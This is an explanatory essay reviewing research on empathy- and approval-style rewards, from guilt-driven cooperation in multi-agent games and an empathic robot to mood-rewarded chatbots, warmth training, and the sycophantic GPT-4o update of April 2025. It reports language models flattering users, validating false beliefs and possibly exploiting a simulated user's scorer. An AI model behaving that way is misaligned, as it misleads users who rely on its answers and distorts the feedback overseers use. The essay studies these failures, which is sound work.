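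Guilt is fairly close to an empathy-style reward, because the penalty shrinks when the other players do better. But the penalty also shrinks when the guilty agent becomes poorer, which helps nobody. Envy rewards an agent for another player's losses, and it produced restraint only because of how Harvest works. So good group results in these games are weak evidence that any agent has acquired something like concern for others.

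The agents' cooperation was also fragile. Delaying the guilt penalty removed its benefit, and selfish players could exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it. In one two-player game, guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other player. But they learned to do this while the guilt penalty applied, so we can't tell whether they would have been generous in a different game.

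### A robot that imagines being a cat

Imagining someone else's position is closer to empathy than comparing scores is. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman put a simulated robot in a room with a wandering cat. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation. When the two collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. The cat was the only danger in the room and left if harmed, so an ordinary robot had a reason to harm it.

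The empathic robot also imagined swapping places with the cat, and used its own experience to estimate how good the cat's position would be for a robot. It then chose actions according to a weighted average:

value = s × (value of its own position) + (1 − s) × (value of the other's position),

where s is its selfishness. Robots with lower selfishness harmed fewer cats. They learned more slowly, but eventually managed to survive without harming the cat. A robot that simply lost 100 points for each harmed cat also learned to avoid harm, so empathy was not the only way to get this result.

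In a second test, the robot shared a room with a person, and both could collect batteries. Each party's first battery was worth 1 point to them, their second 0.9, and so on, so a robot with three batteries would gain 0.7 from another, while a person with none would gain 1. The split was most equal when the robot gave both parties equal weight. At a selfishness of 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the person, who moved at random.

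Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand and let the robot imagine the cat's position when the cat was out of sight. They also had the robot assume that the cat wanted the same things as the robot. They note that this fails when interests differ, since a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket but a cat would not. A pretrained language model already has some ability to work out what another party wants, so the researchers were supplying something that pretraining might otherwise provide.

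### Noticing distress and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents that try to keep their own bodily state healthy. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own state. Across three simple environments, agents helped their partners only when the partner's distress affected them too.

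This result matches Byrnes's view that understanding what someone wants gives an onlooker no reason to help them. But it is expected, because an agent rewarded only for its own state has no reason to help a partner that cannot help it in return. It is more informative that the agents could learn to read a partner's distress from its outward expressions, using their own expressions of distress as a guide. This relied on the assumption that agent and partner had similar bodies.

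Other recent work relaxes the conditions of the 2018 experiment. Agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) use their own learned rewards to judge how others are doing, without seeing the others' scores, and they cooperate in three games. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tests the limits of inequity aversion among agents that differ, where equal earnings may no longer be fair. All these experiments use small games. They show that a social reward can produce cooperation in a learner with no culture, but not that this behaviour would amount to kindness outside those games.

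### Cheering up a simulated friend

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, rewarded a language model with seven billion parameters for improving the mood of a simulated user. A second language model played the user, who had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, this second model inferred how the user felt and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasted up to ten turns, and the final score was the reward.

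The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 13.3 and left 76 per cent of users with a score below 10. The best trained version averaged 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left only 9 per cent of users that unhappy. In casual conversations, which it was not trained on, its average rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

Wang and colleagues credit the reward for this improvement rather than emotional knowledge the model already had, because nobody had fine-tuned the model to give emotional support. But its pretraining text surely included many letters, novels and forum posts in which people comfort one another. The researchers used only 500 scenarios, far too few to teach a randomly initialized network to write a sentence. Their prompt also told the model that it was good at making friends feel better.

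The reward seems to have mostly developed abilities the model already had, as the cultural-learning reading would predict. The best model occasionally showed deeper understanding of the user's feelings from the start, and it came to do so about eight times as often. Early in training, such replies tended to lower the user's mood, but later they raised it.

Training with a simulated user who was harder to please produced worse models. With the harder user, the best method scored 66.4 on the ordinary test. A version that answered without first writing out its reasoning scored 19.8, compared with 61.7 with the easier user. This fits Karpathy's argument that a model needs some competence before rewards can improve it.

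The study leaves open whether the model learned to help people or to satisfy this particular scorer. The same language model played the user in training and in the main test, and a simulated person can be pleased by advice that would harm a real one. The researchers ruled out one way of exploiting the score, writing longer replies. They also tested for side effects on mathematics, programming and following instructions, but those tests don't show whether the model became less honest.

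### Warmth learned from rewritten answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) focused mainly on honesty in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping each reply's meaning and factual content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, without using a reward, and tested the models with questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

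The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing those two models to be warm, without training them, also made them less reliable, but the effect was less consistent.

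The rewritten replies were supposed to preserve the facts, so training on them should not have taught the models to get facts wrong. Training for warmth seems to have also made the models soften unwelcome truths, because people who speak warmly tend to do this too. However, GPT-4o's instructions also told it to validate the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend this from feelings to beliefs.

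The gap between warm and original models widened when users expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.23 points when they expressed admiration for the model. The warm models' mistakes therefore look more like sparing users' feelings than seeking their approval. An empathy-style reward based on users' moods might produce the same mistakes.

The warmth training gave the models no score to exploit, but all five had already been through post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and error could come from human writing or from earlier training on people's preferences. Repeating the experiment on base models would help separate these explanations.

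### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Games allow a closer comparison with the apple pickers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and colleagues rewarded a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, for how it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

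One of the moral rewards was utilitarian, an empathy-style reward that added the two players' points together. Cooperating then always earns more than defecting, with 6 points rather than 4 against a cooperator and 4 rather than 2 against a defector. Another reward followed a rule of duty and penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated.

The model learned to follow these rewards, and some of what it learned carried over to four other games with two players and two moves. But this transfer broke down when the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions, and the model chose almost at random when the prompt gave no payoffs. Someone who had come to care about fairness would make the same choices under the new labels. The model seems to have learned partly to prefer a label, which is a new but rather shallow habit. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the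 test games are too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general.

A later study, *Pedagogical Games*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, found much broader transfer. It trained language models with explicit moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in interactive settings with quite different subject matter. The games included no explanation of harm, so the models must have connected cooperation in the games with ideas they had acquired elsewhere, most likely from text.

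This is better evidence that a reward can bring out an existing disposition, but it also shows that a reward does not always do so. Games in which the whole group contributes to a shared fund produced the effect, while two-player games of returning favours did not. The games also had to suit the model's ability. If pretraining were like cultural learning, we would expect transfer from both kinds of game, since people often write about returning favours.

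### The ChatGPT update that pleased too much

Approval-style rewards have had a much larger trial outside the laboratory. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is about as direct an approval reward as a company can collect. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

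OpenAI's tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. We would expect these results if the model had learned to please the people who score it, because the usual checks also depended partly on whether people were pleased.

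The episode is less useful as an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after. Its account also suggests that the model already tended to flatter, since the main reward had been holding flattery in check. If so, the thumbs-up reward mostly strengthened that tendency rather than creating it.

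### When flattery appears during training

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy in three ways: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's stated opinions, and gives personal advice that protects the user's self-image. The table averages their results across the three models.

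| Measure | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-and-test comparisons. The average rise in those four was 4.2 points, and the average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. On opinions, the base models already agreed with the user about 72 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The largest rise after the example-answer stage was 11.7 points, in one model's agreement with users' opinions during its final training on tasks with checkable answers.

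Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as preference pairs. However, in the preference data, the answers raters chose activated the pattern more than the ones they rejected, for all three models. Preference training therefore pushed the models towards sycophancy, though often with little visible effect.

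These results count against the view that approval training creates flattery from nothing, but they don't rule out approval as a cause. Many of the example answers were written by stronger chatbots that had already been through preference training. That training could have made the older chatbots flattering, and the new models could then have learned flattery by imitating their answers. The three models are also small, and their developers did the preference training with DPO or a variant of it, rather than with a reward model. Heavier reward training could have a larger effect.

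### Mixed results on base models

Studies disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. Earlier research found sycophancy in one company's pretrained models, but a later test did not find it in OpenAI's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. That measure doesn't separate how much the user's claim sways the model from how confident the model was in its original answer.

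Suppose a user's objection divides the odds of a correct answer by seven. A model that was 99 per cent sure goes from odds of 99 to 1 to about 14 to 1, and keeps its answer. A model that was 80 per cent sure goes from 4 to 1 to 4 to 7, and changes its answer, although the objection had the same influence on both. The paper, which examines 13 models from before and after post-training, finds that post-training changes how firmly a model holds its answer much more than how it responds to the claim. This might explain why the base models in the table abandoned correct answers more often than the post-trained ones.

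Different kinds of sycophancy may also appear at different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier findings. In one, the model OLMo 2 began to favour answers suggested in the prompt within a few billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny part of the total. In the other, base models rarely gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it without giving a reason, but post-trained models did.

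A model can easily learn from text to follow suggestions, even without any wish to please, because a document that proposes an answer usually goes on to accept it. Backing down when challenged without an argument seems more likely to come from post-training, though imitation could still explain it, because the example answers include many polite apologies. Yang and colleagues found high rates of backing down in base models too, but their simulated users went on to offer arguments and citations, which give a model more reason to reconsider.

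### A human habit at an inhuman rate

A model could flatter users because it copied the habit from people or because it learned in training that flattery earns a higher reward. The mathematics of reward training suggests that both explanations can be true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces a path from biased human comparisons to a biased reward model and then to a more sycophantic language model. As *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the mechanism, training strengthens a link between agreement and high reward that is already present in the starting model's answers.

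The formula for reward training with a KL penalty shows why. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for any other answer. The rate of agreement then changes by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together, and E is the average. Both are calculated over the starting model's own answers. If that model never agreed with anyone, the covariance would be zero.

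If the starting model agrees 40 per cent of the time and raters give agreeable answers half a point more than the others, agreement rises to 52 per cent with β = 1 and to 99 per cent with β = 0.1. Each sentence might still be something a friendly person would say, but hardly anyone agrees with people that often.

The content of a model's flattery can come from people while its frequency comes from the score. This account fits the GPT-4o update and explains how raters' preferences could matter even if base models already tend to agree. It fits the advice results less well. Base models protected users' self-image in 47 per cent of cases, which rose to 78 per cent after training on example answers, before any preference training. Many people who answer strangers' personal questions online are blunt, and base models are trained on plenty of their answers. Developers seem to have taught the extra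 tact by example, as part of the assistant's manner.

Testing a model in unfamiliar situations could help show whether it flatters because it copied a human habit or because it learned to exploit its raters. People usually flatter those who can do something for them, and most stop when a friend is about to make a dangerous mistake. A model that copied the habit should show similar limits. A model that learned to exploit its raters should flatter most where they are least likely to notice, even if no human flatterer would behave that way.

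### The missing matched comparison

No study appears to have given the same social reward to a pretrained learner and an untrained one. Tennant's group came closest, giving moral rewards to game-playing agents that learned from scratch and later giving similar rewards to the pretrained model Gemma. But the agents and Gemma differed in size, design and how the game was presented to them. Gemma had also been post-trained to follow instructions, so its results do not isolate the effect of pretraining either.

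The other experiments differ even more. The empathic robot used networks of about 20,000 parameters, saw 25 squares and had five possible moves, including staying still. The Tencent model had more than 300,000 times as many parameters and could write any text. Its reward depended on a conversation, while the robot's depended on staying out of a cat's way. If the language model's kindness generalizes more widely, pretraining is a plausible reason, but so are the model's size, its architecture and the richer task.

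A fairer test would start with two copies of the same network, one with random parameters and one pretrained on human text, and give them the same reward in the same games. Number games would suit this, because the random copy could learn them without being able to read. A third copy could first train on the output of random programs, like the model in *Learning to Learn a Language*. If it did as well as the copy pretrained on human text, a general readiness to learn would explain that copy's advantage over the random one, without any need for human culture.

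Testing the copies outside the games would be the hard part, because the random copy would not understand a situation described in words. Researchers could train it on text afterwards, while still giving it the social reward in the games. It would then receive social rewards before it learned a culture, as a child does. If it behaved more considerately in new situations than an identical network that had learned the text first, the order of training would matter. If the two behaved alike, it would be harder to argue that a model differs from a child because its rewards come late.
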